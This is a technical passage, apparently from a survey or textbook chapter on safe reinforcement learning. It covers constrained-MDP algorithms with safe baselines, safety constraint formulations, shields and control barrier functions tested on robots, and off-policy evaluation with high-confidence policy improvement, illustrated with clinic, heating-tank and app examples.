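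*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced OptPess-LP, an algorithm that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It raises the estimated reward of rarely tried actions, much as UCBVI does, and also raises their estimated cost. It then solves the linear programme for a CMDP with these adjusted estimates. At first the added cost is so large that even the baseline might appear to exceed the limit, so the algorithm runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost estimate drops below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.

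In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept using the baseline policy for very long periods. Their own algorithm, also called DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism by assuming the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. They tested it on a ring of three states and on a simulated media stream with a buffer of up to 20 packets. DOPE began exploring effectively much sooner than OptPess-LP. Neither algorithm exceeded the cost limit, but one without the cost penalty often did.

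DOPE still begins by running the baseline for about S²AH⁴/d² episodes, where d is the baseline's safety margin. If the app's baseline sends 10 prompts and the limit is 20, that is about 260 million patients. DOPE is given the baseline's cost at the start, but it needs these episodes to estimate that cost precisely enough for its linear programme. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) introduces DOPE+, a variant whose regret bound is smaller by a factor of √H. In a test of 200,000 episodes on a three-state problem, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE.

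### The mixing rule

S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, uses the baseline's known cost directly and can explore from the first episode. Before each episode it picks a promising policy that might satisfy the limit, and calculates w, the highest cost that policy could plausibly have. If w is above the limit, it runs the baseline for the whole episode with probability

p = (w − b) / (w − J₀),

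where J₀ is the baseline's cost. Otherwise it runs the new policy.

Suppose the limit on average injury risk is 0.10, the baseline injures 5% of patients, and the pessimistic estimate of the new policy's risk, w, is 0.60. The clinic then runs the baseline with probability p = 0.50/0.55, or in about 91% of episodes. Even if the new policy's risk is 0.60, the average risk is 0.91 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.60, or about 0.10. If the baseline injures 9% of patients instead, p = 0.50/0.51, and the clinic runs it in about 98% of episodes. To observe 100 patients on the new policy, the clinic has to treat about 1,100 people in total if the baseline injures 5%, and about 5,100 if it injures 9%. As the data accumulate, w falls, and once it reaches 0.10 the clinic no longer needs the baseline.

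As with EpsMix, the limit applies to the average risk before the treatment is drawn, so the clinic can sometimes stop breaking the limit just by changing how it assigns patients. Suppose it treats a thousand patients and either gives treatment A to every fifth patient or gives each patient a one-in-five chance of A. Both methods cause 100 injuries on average, but the first breaks the limit 200 times and the second never breaks it.

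The S-OPS guarantee holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, but the distribution of costs must stay the same. If icy pavements cause more injuries in winter, a baseline measured in summer may then exceed the cost limit.

### Searching for a safer baseline

A clinic whose baseline barely meets the limit learns slowly even if much safer treatments exist. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, proved that the regret of S-OPS is at most of the order of √K/d, leaving out the size of the problem. The original analysis had given √K/d² for margins below 1. Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin:

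1. From the data so far, it finds the policy that could have the largest margin in any plausible model. With high probability, this optimistic margin is at least ζ.
2. If the starting baseline's margin is at least half the optimistic figure, it keeps that baseline and ends the search.
3. Otherwise it calculates the smallest margin the new policy could plausibly have. If that is at least half the optimistic figure, the new policy becomes the baseline and the search ends.
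4. If neither margin is large enough, it mixes the new policy with the starting baseline by the S-OPS rule. Once the new policy has run, it updates its estimates and returns to the first step.

The search ends with a baseline whose margin is at least ζ/2, and S-OPS then uses that baseline to learn about reward. The limit holds in every episode of both phases. The total regret is at most of the order of

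√K/ζ + 1/(dζ),

or √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) in the paper's symbols, where T is the number of episodes and ρ the Slater margin. A small starting margin now adds only a one-off cost. With d = 0.01, ζ = 0.05 and a million episodes, √K/d is 100,000, while the two terms of the new bound come to 20,000 + 2,000.

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm can avoid either term if it stays within the cost limit in every episode. The first term comes from policies close to the limit. After 10,000 patients, the standard error of a 10% injury rate is 0.3 percentage points, so a clinic can't reliably distinguish a rate of 10.0% from one of 10.3%. To stay within the limit in both cases, it has to keep about 570 patients (6%) on treatment B. If the true rate was 10.0%, those patients received a less effective treatment unnecessarily. If the safest alternative had an injury rate of 9% instead of B's 5%, the clinic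 would need to put 2,300 patients on it.

The second term comes from not knowing which policy is safer. Suppose there are two untried treatments, one far below the cost limit and one so far above it that giving both equally would exceed the limit. Until the clinic can tell them apart, it can give them to only about a fraction d/ζ of patients. Telling them apart takes about 1/ζ² observations, so the clinic needs about (1/ζ²) / (d/ζ) = 1/(dζ) patients in total.

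The upper and lower bounds match only in K, d and ζ, because the lower bound's proof uses a one-step problem with three actions, while the upper bound also depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps. For the app with a baseline of 10 prompts and a Slater margin of 20, the search could take about 130 million patients, half of DOPE's starting period, because the formula has dζ where DOPE's has d².

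### Without a known safe policy, or without a margin

If nobody can supply a safe baseline, some patients will have to face an excess risk. CV-OPS, also from Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, finds a strictly safe policy by trial and error and then passes it to S-OPS. This keeps the sum of positive violations below a constant, regardless of the number of patients. But the constant grows with 1/ζ⁴, which is 160,000 for a margin of 0.05 before any other factors, so the bound offers no protection in a trial of ordinary size. OptPess-PrimalDual, from Liu, Zhou and colleagues, also has bounded violation, but it bounds only the signed total, in which patients treated more safely than the limit requires can offset those exposed to excess risk.

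Both algorithms require some policy to be strictly below the limit. If a clinic sets its limit at the lowest injury rate that any treatment can achieve, ζ is zero. The mixing rule then gives p = 1, and the baseline runs forever unless the learner can establish that another policy is just as safe.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) presents WC-OPS, an algorithm that does not need the margin. It chooses among all policies that might satisfy the limit given the data, and this set shrinks towards the policies that do. Its bounds on regret and positive violations both grow with √K and do not depend on the margin. An earlier algorithm, OptCMDP, already achieved this for costs with a fixed distribution. WC-OPS can also handle costs that change arbitrarily, but then it guarantees only a fraction of the best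 reward and limits only the signed violations.

| Algorithm | Strictly safe policy | Positive violations | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Known | None | √K/d + 1/min{d, d²} |
| DOPE+ | Known | None | √K/d + 1/d² |
| S-OPS | Known | None | √K/d |
| MA-OPS | Known | None | √K/ζ + 1/(dζ) |
| CV-OPS | Exists but unknown | At most 1/ζ⁴ | √K/min{ζ, ζ²} + 1/ζ⁴ |
| WC-OPS, fixed cost distribution | Need not exist | √K | √K |

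*The bounds leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the problem.*

The algorithm in the last row avoids the slower learning caused by a small margin only because it permits more violations. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose positive violations grow more slowly than √K has worst-case regret of at least order √K/ζ. A clinic with a small margin therefore has to accept either slower learning or more patients above the limit. The published bound for WC-OPS gives little idea of how many patients would exceed the limit, because with the app's numbers it becomes stricter than the worst conceivable outcome only after about 180 billion patients.

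### From listed states to neural networks

Like CUCRL2 and StepMix, the algorithms in the table work only when states and actions are few enough to list. Bura and colleagues name this as the main limitation of DOPE, and Liu, Li and Yang leave larger problems to future work. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) addresses larger problems by assuming that the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions, so the learner estimates the weights instead of a separate probability for every state. The guarantee depends on someone choosing functions that describe the system correctly.

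Neural networks provide neither counts nor known functions, and confidence intervals derived from them have no comparable proof. Müller and colleagues point out that most neural-network methods for cost limits are primal-dual. Their costs therefore oscillate above and below the limit during learning, and the benchmark results for PPO-Lagrangian are consistent with this.

The mixing rule transfers more easily than the rest because it needs only the baseline's cost and an upper bound on the new policy's cost, whether that policy is a table or a network. If 10 of the first 100 patients on a new network are injured, the 95% upper bound on its injury rate is about 16%. If the baseline's injury rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, the clinic could use the network for a little under half of its patients.

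But a network changes with every update, so the 100 patients were treated by a version that no longer exists. The clinic could keep the bound valid by freezing the network for several hundred patients at a time, but a trial of 1,000 people would then allow only a few updates.

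## Keeping out of dangerous states

Policies with the same average number of unsafe steps can carry very different risks. Suppose a heating controller makes a decision every three minutes, as the one in Darmstadt did, so a one-day episode has 480 steps. One policy overheats the water tank for ten steps in a row on 1% of days. Another overheats it for a single step on 10% of days. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps a day, so any limit on expected cost that allows one also allows the other. The first policy is worse if half an hour of overheating ruins the seals but three minutes does no harm. The second is worse if any overheating triggers an emergency shutdown, because it causes shutdowns on ten times as many days.

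*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much damage can vary between episodes when only its average is limited. In its example, each move to the left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends both. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy moves left exactly five times. When only the average has to be 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time and earns the same reward on average. It does no damage in 17% of episodes, but more than 10 units in 13%.

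### Limits that look beyond the average

Write N for the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Designers can limit several features of N besides its average.

| Limit | What it restricts | Ten unsafe steps on 1% of days | One unsafe step on 10% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of N | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any violation | P(N ≥ 1) | 1% | 10% |
| Chance at each step | P(step h is unsafe), for every h | 0.02% | 0.02% |
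| Worst cases | Average of N over the worst 1% of days | 10 | 1 |

*The third row assumes that overheating is equally likely at any time of day.*

Statisticians call the measure in the last row the *conditional value at risk*. It depends heavily on the share of days chosen. Over the worst 10% of days, both policies average one unsafe step. A stricter limit requires every step to be safe with probability one, and both policies break it.

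Some of these limits imply others. A day with any overheating adds at least 1 to the count, so P(N ≥ 1) can't exceed the average of N. Keeping the average at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of overheating at or below 1%. The reverse is false, because a 1% chance of overheating allows an average as high as 4.8 if the tank stays too hot all day whenever it overheats. A limit on the worst days also limits the average, since the worst days are at least as bad as the rest. If the worst 1% of days average less than one unsafe step, the chance of overheating is below 1%.

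Limiting the risk at each step gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. If the chance of overheating is limited to 0.1% per step, overheating can still occur on up to 48% of days. To guarantee overheating on at most 1% of days with a per-step limit, the designer can allow a chance of only about 0.002% per step.

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven kinds of limit and prove several such relations. They note that the chance of any violation is hard to optimise directly, so most researchers use an approximation such as the expected count. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) takes this approach and tightens the limits enough to preserve the required safety up to a chosen time. The substitution lets researchers use the algorithms for expected cost again, but it rules out some acceptable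 policies. If overheating is tolerable on 1% of a plant's days, the first policy in the table should be acceptable, but that policy's average of 0.1 is ten times the substitute limit.

### Shields

A *safety filter* checks each action that a policy proposes, rather than the policy as a whole, and replaces any action that could lead to a dangerous state. The policy can then be anything, including a half-trained neural network.

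A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute from a formal model, meaning a list of states, actions and transition probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe the classical version:

1. Engineers mark the bad states in the model.
2. For every other state, a program calculates the lowest possible probability of ever reaching a bad one, assuming the safest actions from then on.
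3. An action counts as safe if it does not raise that probability.
4. While the system runs, the shield lets safe actions through and replaces any other action with a safe one.

Some shields instead give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for small simulated grid worlds, such as a slippery cliff beside lava. The software generates the model, computes the risk of every action in every state, and removes the risky ones from the learner's options at each training step.

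When the tolerated risk is zero, the classical shield stops every unsafe policy and never interferes with a safe one. But it also blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a bad state, which in many systems may be most actions.

A shield can be relaxed to permit actions that raise the risk only a little, but these small increases add up. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a 10% risk is unavoidable, and taking either of two optional gambles would raise it to 19%. A shield that checks each gamble separately may allow both, for a total risk of 27.1%.

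Heck and colleagues prove that once some risk is allowed, no shield can always stop every unsafe policy without restricting a safe one. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room, each room offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the tolerated risk of disaster is 50%. A policy that would choose the disastrous action in only one room, whether left or right, meets the limit. A policy that would choose it in both rooms causes disaster every time. When the robot is in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. To avoid restricting either safe policy, it has to permit the disastrous action in both rooms, which also permits the unsafe policy.

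One solution is to decide beforehand which risky actions to allow. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then add choices from a log. They keep each addition only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the safety limit. Additions must wait until an episode ends, because changing the shield partway through can allow unsafe policies.

Another solution, from *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), is to give the policy a risk budget that it must divide among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. In the coin-toss example, it could assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, for an average of 50%. The shield then permits the disastrous action in the left room and blocks it in the right. Under mild assumptions, every policy that this shield allows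 is safe, and every safe policy can be allowed if it divides its budget suitably.

### Control barrier functions

Temperatures and joint angles vary continuously, so engineers often describe the safe region with a formula instead of a list. A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a tank with a limit of 85 °C, h can be the remaining gap, 85 − T. The filter then limits how fast the gap may close. If it may shrink by at most a fifth per step, the rule is

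hₜ₊₁ ≥ 0.8·hₜ.

At 80 °C, the gap to the 85 °C limit is 5 °C. The gap must be at least 4 °C after the next step, so the temperature may rise by at most 1 °C. If the learned policy's burner setting would add 3 °C, the filter replaces it with the closest setting that adds no more than 1 °C. If the temperature rises by the full amount allowed each time, the next two permitted rises are 0.8 °C and 0.64 °C, so the tank can approach 85 °C but never pass it.

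That calculation assumes a perfect model. If the prediction can be wrong by 0.5 °C, a planned rise of 1 °C could turn out to be 1.5 °C. The filter therefore has to limit the planned rise to 0.5 °C.

If the filter ignored the error, the gap could fall to 0.8h − 0.5 at each step. In the worst case it would settle where h = 0.8h − 0.5, which gives h = −2.5 and a temperature of 87.5 °C. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for the speed of robot joints, in which the overshoot is at most the model error divided by the rate at which the gap may close. Here the overshoot is at most 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 °C. Allowing for the error reduces the usable range by the same amount. At 82.5 °C the permitted planned rise is zero, and above that the filter must choose actions predicted to lower the temperature.

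The rule also works only if the burner setting controls the temperature directly. If hot metal keeps warming the water after the burner stops, the filter has to account for how fast the tank is heating as well as how hot it is. Muraccioli and colleagues similarly account for both the position and speed of robot joints, because motors change a joint's acceleration and not its position. Their filter makes a joint brake harder the closer it is to its limit and the faster it is moving towards it.

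### Fallback controllers

The fallback controller in Darmstadt took over only after the temperature had left its permitted range, so it could end a violation but not prevent one.

The filter predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to and checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe from there. If it could, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback acts immediately. For example, if the tank warms by another 2 °C after the burners switch off, the filter has to reject any action that would take the temperature above 83 °C. If the fallback could keep the system safe at the start and the predictions are correct, it can always do so later, because the filter only allows actions that keep the fallback viable.

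### Tests on robots

Muraccioli and colleagues built a barrier filter that works with existing policies without retraining. At each control step, it searches for the command closest to the policy's own that respects limits on joint position, speed and torque and avoids collisions between parts of the robot.

They first tested it on a seven-jointed arm, with a publicly available policy trained without safety constraints. Over ten trips between two targets 20 cm apart, the filter did not measurably change the arm's path. They then changed the reference position from the one used in training. Without the filter, a joint passed its limit and the arm shut itself down. The filter kept that joint within range.

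The harder test used a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. Its walking policy was trained with a method that randomly ends episodes when the robot breaks a limit. One version of the filter stays close to the policy's torques, and the other stays close to the accelerations those torques would produce. Each ran on the real robot for about a minute.

| Violations per second on the real H1 | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
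|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The 92% reduction in the total comes almost entirely from torque, which a filter can cap directly. Joint speed depends on how the body responds. The torque version reduced joint speed violations only a little, and the acceleration version did worse than no filter. In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, both versions eliminated all violations. The real robot's weight differed from the weight in the manufacturer's model by over 8 kg, or more than 10%, and manual corrections removed only part of the error.

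In 200 simulated trials at high walking speed, the torque version of the filter raised the median time before a trial ended from 2.59 seconds to 3.10. Every unfiltered trial ended because a joint passed a limit or two body parts came too close, while every filtered trial ended in a fall. But the unfiltered policy lasted about as long as the filtered one when the simulation ignored these violations, so the filter protected the hardware without making the robot better at staying upright.

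*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to training. The method, developed at Caltech, checks each update to the policy instead of each action. It accepts a change that PPO proposes to the network if the estimated safety cost would rise no faster than the remaining margin allows. Otherwise, it looks for the closest change that meets this condition. If the first policy is safe, the theory bounds violations throughout training by an amount that depends on estimation errors.

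Policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone were trained in simulation, with five training runs per task and 10-second episodes. The humanoid had to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 m, crawl with its base and head no higher than 0.2 m, and walk without leaning too far. The drone had to keep at least 10 cm from moving obstacles and the edge of its arena. The target chance of any violation was 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone.

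On squatting, the method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. Plain PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well once the researchers had found the right penalty weight, but that weight varied by task. The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed in its arena, though the paper gives no violation rates for these runs.

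Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet the conditions of their theorems. The theory requires the number of trial runs per update to grow with the size of the network. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters, so even under favourable assumptions an error of 0.1 would require hundreds of millions of runs per update, but the experiment used 4,096 simulated robots. The estimates also contain biases of unknown size.

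Training directly on the probability of any violation tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so the method used the expected number of unsafe steps instead. It also discounted later violations by 1% per step, which weakens the link between that number and the probability of a violation. For a 500-step humanoid episode, the formula turns the 10% target into a bound about 30 times larger. A 300% bound on a probability guarantees nothing, so the evidence that these policies are safe comes from the simulated tests and the demonstrations.

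### Learning the model safely

All these filters need a model, but reinforcement learning is most useful when nobody has a good one. The usual approach is to learn a model, estimate its uncertainty, and treat an action as dangerous if it would be dangerous under any plausible version of the model.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield using earlier data or a simulator. They estimate a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, and compute the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The ranges contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, and if they do, the shield is safe from the start. More data narrow the ranges, so the shield blocks fewer actions. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates could fail to keep the system safe.

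For continuous systems, *ACTSAFE* (2024), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, starts with a set of policies already known to be safe. It runs the policy in that set that would visit the situations where its model's predictions are least certain, and uses the data to improve the model. It then adds policies close enough to a safe one that their expected cost must be within the limit, even in the worst plausible model. Once the set is large enough, it switches to maximising reward. It explores first because an optimistic learner that only looked for reward might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy was safe.

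Checking every plausible model is usually impossible, so Vignola and colleagues sample a finite number and require the policy to meet a slightly tighter safety limit in each. Their algorithm maximises reward throughout, but requires every policy to visit enough uncertain situations. Exploration ends when no safe policy can visit enough of them.

In a test of the method, a remote-controlled race car had to drive around a stack of tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The safety constraint limited the energy lost in collisions. After initial training on recorded drives, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit in all three runs. A version that used the average prediction of its models lost more energy in collisions during training.

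The proof does not apply to the car, because it covers a different type of model. For a system with ten state variables and a moderately inaccurate starting model, the proof's formula requires more than a billion samples. Vignola and colleagues call this a conservative worst case and find that far fewer are enough in practice. Their guarantee also covers only expected cost.

These methods reduce the problem of unknown dynamics but do not remove it. Like the learners that obey a cost limit from the first episode, both algorithms need a safe starting policy. They also assume a known bound on how irregular the true system can be. Someone has to supply that bound, and even a manufacturer's figures can be badly wrong, as with the H1's weight.

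### Actions that cannot be undone

Conventional learning algorithms, like CUCRL2, assume that no action does permanent damage. Wachi and colleagues cite an exception, Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 algorithm, which explores only where it can guarantee a return to the initial safe state.

Allowing only reversible actions protects against dead ends but also rules out useful irreversible actions, such as surgery. A person can approve such actions one at a time, but this slows learning. Gradual exploration can also rule out useful behavior. For example, a motor may run safely at low and high speeds but shake itself apart in between. A learner that extends its safe policies in small steps will never reach the high speeds. Vignola and colleagues guarantee optimality only among the policies that such steps can reach.

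### Dangers that no sensor shows

A filter for the tank can keep the thermometer reading below 85 °C while some of the water gets hotter. If the water near the heating element is 3 °C hotter than at the sensor, it can reach 88 °C without any recorded violation. Engineers who know about the difference can lower the limit to 82 °C. They can also estimate quantities they can't measure. For example, the H1 has no force sensors, so Muraccioli and colleagues inferred the forces on its feet from the torque at its knees. They suspect that the delay in these estimates contributed to the remaining speed violations.

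Margins and estimates only help with dangers that somebody has thought of. The H1 filter had no rule against falling, so the robot could stay within every limit and still fall. The best protection against dangers nobody anticipated is a safeguard that depends on neither the model nor the software, such as a pressure relief valve on the tank.

### Filters that block the task

Safety limits can conflict, leaving no command that satisfies them all. In simulations of the H1 on uneven ground, the filter found no permitted command in about 5% of cases with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. Muraccioli and colleagues tried either braking the joints or temporarily returning control to the learned policy with its torque capped. Neither response significantly changed how long the robot kept walking, and the formal guarantee lapses with both. They suggest ranking the limits so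 that the filter relaxes a speed limit before it allows a collision.

A filter can also block learning. Filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration, As and colleagues warn, because a filter rejects dangerous actions but does not direct the learner to informative safe ones. They propose making exploration part of the choice among safe policies, as their algorithm does.

### Policies that rely on their filter

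Suppose a heating policy trains with the barrier filter and learns to request full burner power at every step. The filter reduces each request to keep the temperature rise within the permitted amount, so the policy earns the same reward as one that slows the heating itself near 85 °C, and it never learns where the limit is. If the thermometer fails or an engineer removes the filter, the policy will overheat the tank.

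*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents the same effect as an advantage, because the agent can learn its task instead of discovering dangers by trial and error. This is reasonable if the filter stays in place permanently and is as dependable as any other safety equipment. If the filter may be removed later, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it has to correct an action. The size of this penalty is as hard to choose as that of any fixed penalty, but a poor choice is less dangerous because the filter still enforces the limit. Engineers can check whether the policy relies on the filter by running it in a simulator without the filter and counting violations.

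The robot experiments provide little evidence about this problem because both policies that Muraccioli and colleagues tested had been trained without the filter, so the policies could not have learned to depend on it. The researchers left filtering during training to future work. They expect that a filter introduced early could restrict exploration too much, while one introduced late might change little because the policy would already break few limits.

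## Judging a new policy before it acts

A safety filter checks one action at a time, so it can keep a tank below 85 °C while the policy it filters wastes gas every day. An operator also has to assess the policy's overall performance, preferably before it controls anything. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates that performance from records collected under a different policy. Such records can come from normal operation, as Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, so collecting them doesn't require experimenting on patients.

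Suppose that in one state the app sent a message about social support on 10% of days and a general reminder on the other 90%. The average reward was 0.7 after the support message and 0.5 after the reminder, so the old policy earned 0.52 a day. A new policy would reverse the two shares. To estimate its value, the evaluator multiplies each day's reward by a weight:

weight = π(a | s) / π₀(a | s).

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the old one. Days with the support message get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and days with the reminder get 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Over 100 recorded days, the weighted average reward is (10 × 9 × 0.7 + 90 × 1/9 × 0.5)/100 = 0.68, which is the average daily reward under the new policy.

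This is *importance weighting*. It works because the old policy's probabilities cancel:

Σₐ π₀(a | s) · [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] · r(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) · r(s, a).

For a whole course of treatment, the evaluator multiplies the daily weights together, then multiplies the patient's total reward by the result. A patient's chance of responding in a particular way to a given message is the same under both policies, so it also cancels, and the evaluator doesn't need a model of the patient.

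The method requires *overlap*, meaning the old policy must sometimes have done whatever the new one would do. If the clinic's schedule always sent the reminder, its records contain nothing about the support message. Operators can create overlap by having the old policy make some choices at random. If the app chooses among its five actions at random on 10% of days, each action has a probability of at least 2%, so no single day's weight can exceed 50.

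### What each extra decision costs

Weights make an average less reliable because a few records can dominate it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a lower bound on the true mean of n independent values between 0 and B. With 95% confidence, the mean is at least

average − B·√(ln 20 / (2n)).

If an operator runs the new policy itself and returns lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible weighted return, B, is 1. About 150 episodes then bring the bound within 0.1 of the average. With logged data and a weight of up to 9 per decision, B is 9 for one decision and 9³ = 729 for three. The number of episodes needed for the same precision grows with the square of B.

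| Decisions per episode | Largest weight | Logged episodes needed (Hoeffding) | Logged episodes needed if the variance is known (Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12,000 | 4,400 |
| 2 | 81 | 980,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 729 | 80 million | 330,000 |

Bernstein's inequality requires less data because large weights are rare, but the amount still grows about eightfold with each decision. Over the app's 60 days, the largest weight is about 10⁵⁷, so neither inequality is useful.

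Researchers call this the *curse of horizon*. Jiang and Xie point out that the weights stay manageable if the new policy differs from the old one by a factor of at most about 1 + 1/H at each step. For the app, the new policy could raise a message's probability from 10% to at most about 10.2%.

### Sharper estimates and what they assume

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an improvement that needs no further assumptions about the environment. It used 100,000 logged runs of the simulated hill-climbing car mentioned earlier, each with 20 decisions. The average weighted return was 0.191, and no return could be below zero, yet Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. The bound was this low because it depends on the largest possible weighted return, which was over a billion, although the largest in the data was about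 316.

The method caps each weighted return, in this case at around 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the original average. The new bound was 0.154. To avoid biasing the result, the method uses a twentieth of the runs to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound.

*Doubly robust* estimators combine weighting with a model that predicts rewards, and apply the weights only to the model's errors. Suppose a patient's reward was 0.7 on a day with a weight of 9, which plain weighting counts as 6.3. If the model predicted 0.6 for that day's message and also 0.6 on average under the new policy, the doubly robust value is 0.6 + 9 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 1.5. Gazi and colleagues note that with enough data the estimate is correct if either the model or the weights are correct. If the model is poor, however, the weights still multiply large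 errors.

Weighting individual days instead of whole courses, as in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), brings a bigger improvement. Suppose the old policy chose between two messages by coin flip each day, and the new one would always send the first. Only about one course in 10¹⁸ would have the first message on all 60 days, but about half of all recorded days have it. If yesterday's message has no effect on today, the evaluator can average the results from those days. In general, the evaluator needs to know how much more or less often the new policy would visit each state and take each action there than the old one did.

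That approach relies on the state including everything that matters. According to *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019), even a single long record from a stable Markov decision process can be used to evaluate policies very different from the old one. If the process changes over time, it is feasible to evaluate only policies similar to the old one. When a patient tires of prompts, for example, the process changes over time unless the state tracks the fatigue.

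For large problems, evaluators usually train a network to estimate Q, the expected total reward after each action. *Fitted-Q evaluation* repeatedly trains the network to predict the immediate reward plus its current estimate of later rewards, but the estimates may never settle. Jiang and Xie describe a known example in which they diverge even with unlimited data and a class of functions that contains the right answer. Their guarantees require that applying one round of this calculation to any function in the class produces another function in the class. Adding more functions can break this condition, so using a larger network doesn't reliably fix the problem.

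### A test that can return nothing

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), the same three researchers used these lower bounds to decide whether to release a policy. The operator chooses a minimum performance, such as the old policy's, and an error rate δ, such as 5%. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It sets aside four fifths of the records for a test.
2. In the remaining fifth, it searches for the policy with the best predicted performance among those it expects to pass the test.
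3. It calculates a lower bound for that one candidate from the test records.
4. If the bound meets the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

The split matters because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck. If a clinic ran independent tests on 100 policies that were all slightly too weak, and each had a 5% chance of passing by mistake, there would be a 99% chance that at least one passed.

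On the hill-climbing car, the strict version found a better policy from 900 runs, or from 400 with a search designed to avoid overfitting. A version that used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, could find one from as few as 50. Bootstrapping gives only an approximate guarantee, but across all versions, fewer than 0.6% of the policies approved for the car were approved wrongly, well below the 5% limit. The researchers also tested the method on online advertising, using a simulator fitted to a company's data in place of its real customers.

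"No Solution Found" can mean that no better policy exists or that there are too few records to identify one. δ limits how often a bad candidate passes, but bad policies can still make up most of those released. Suppose 95 of 100 candidates are slightly worse than the old policy and 5 are better. If 5% of the bad ones and 60% of the good ones pass, the clinic releases about five bad policies and three good ones.

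The chance of an error also grows with repeated updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's bound on the chance of at least one error in k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 5%, this bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total risk at 5% over those 20 rounds, the clinic would have to test each update at 0.25%, which under Hoeffding's inequality takes twice as much data per test.

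The guarantee also assumes that future patients will respond as past ones did. The researchers note that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because their customers change, and in that case the guarantee is only approximate.

### Learning cautiously from old records

*Offline reinforcement learning* finds a policy entirely from existing records, so optimism works poorly for it. Suppose the support message has an average reward of 0.60 over 400 days, and a new message has 0.75 over four days. An optimistic learner would try the new message and, if that was a mistake, find out over the next few days, but an offline learner would never find out because it cannot collect more data.

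*Pessimistic* algorithms therefore choose the action with the highest lower bound. Using Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the lower bounds are 0.54 for the support message and 0.14 for the new one, so the app keeps sending the support message. For problems with many steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty at each planning step where UCBVI would add a bonus.

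With pessimism, the records don't have to cover every policy. Jiang and Xie show that, under their assumptions, a pessimistic learner does about as well as any policy that the records cover well. Without pessimism, their guarantees require good coverage of all the policies the learner might consider. But a pessimistic learner stays close to existing practice, so it will not recommend an excellent treatment that doctors have never tried. Garcelon and colleagues observe that improving on a baseline policy from its own records often requires a baseline that already explores a good deal.

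### The AI Clinician

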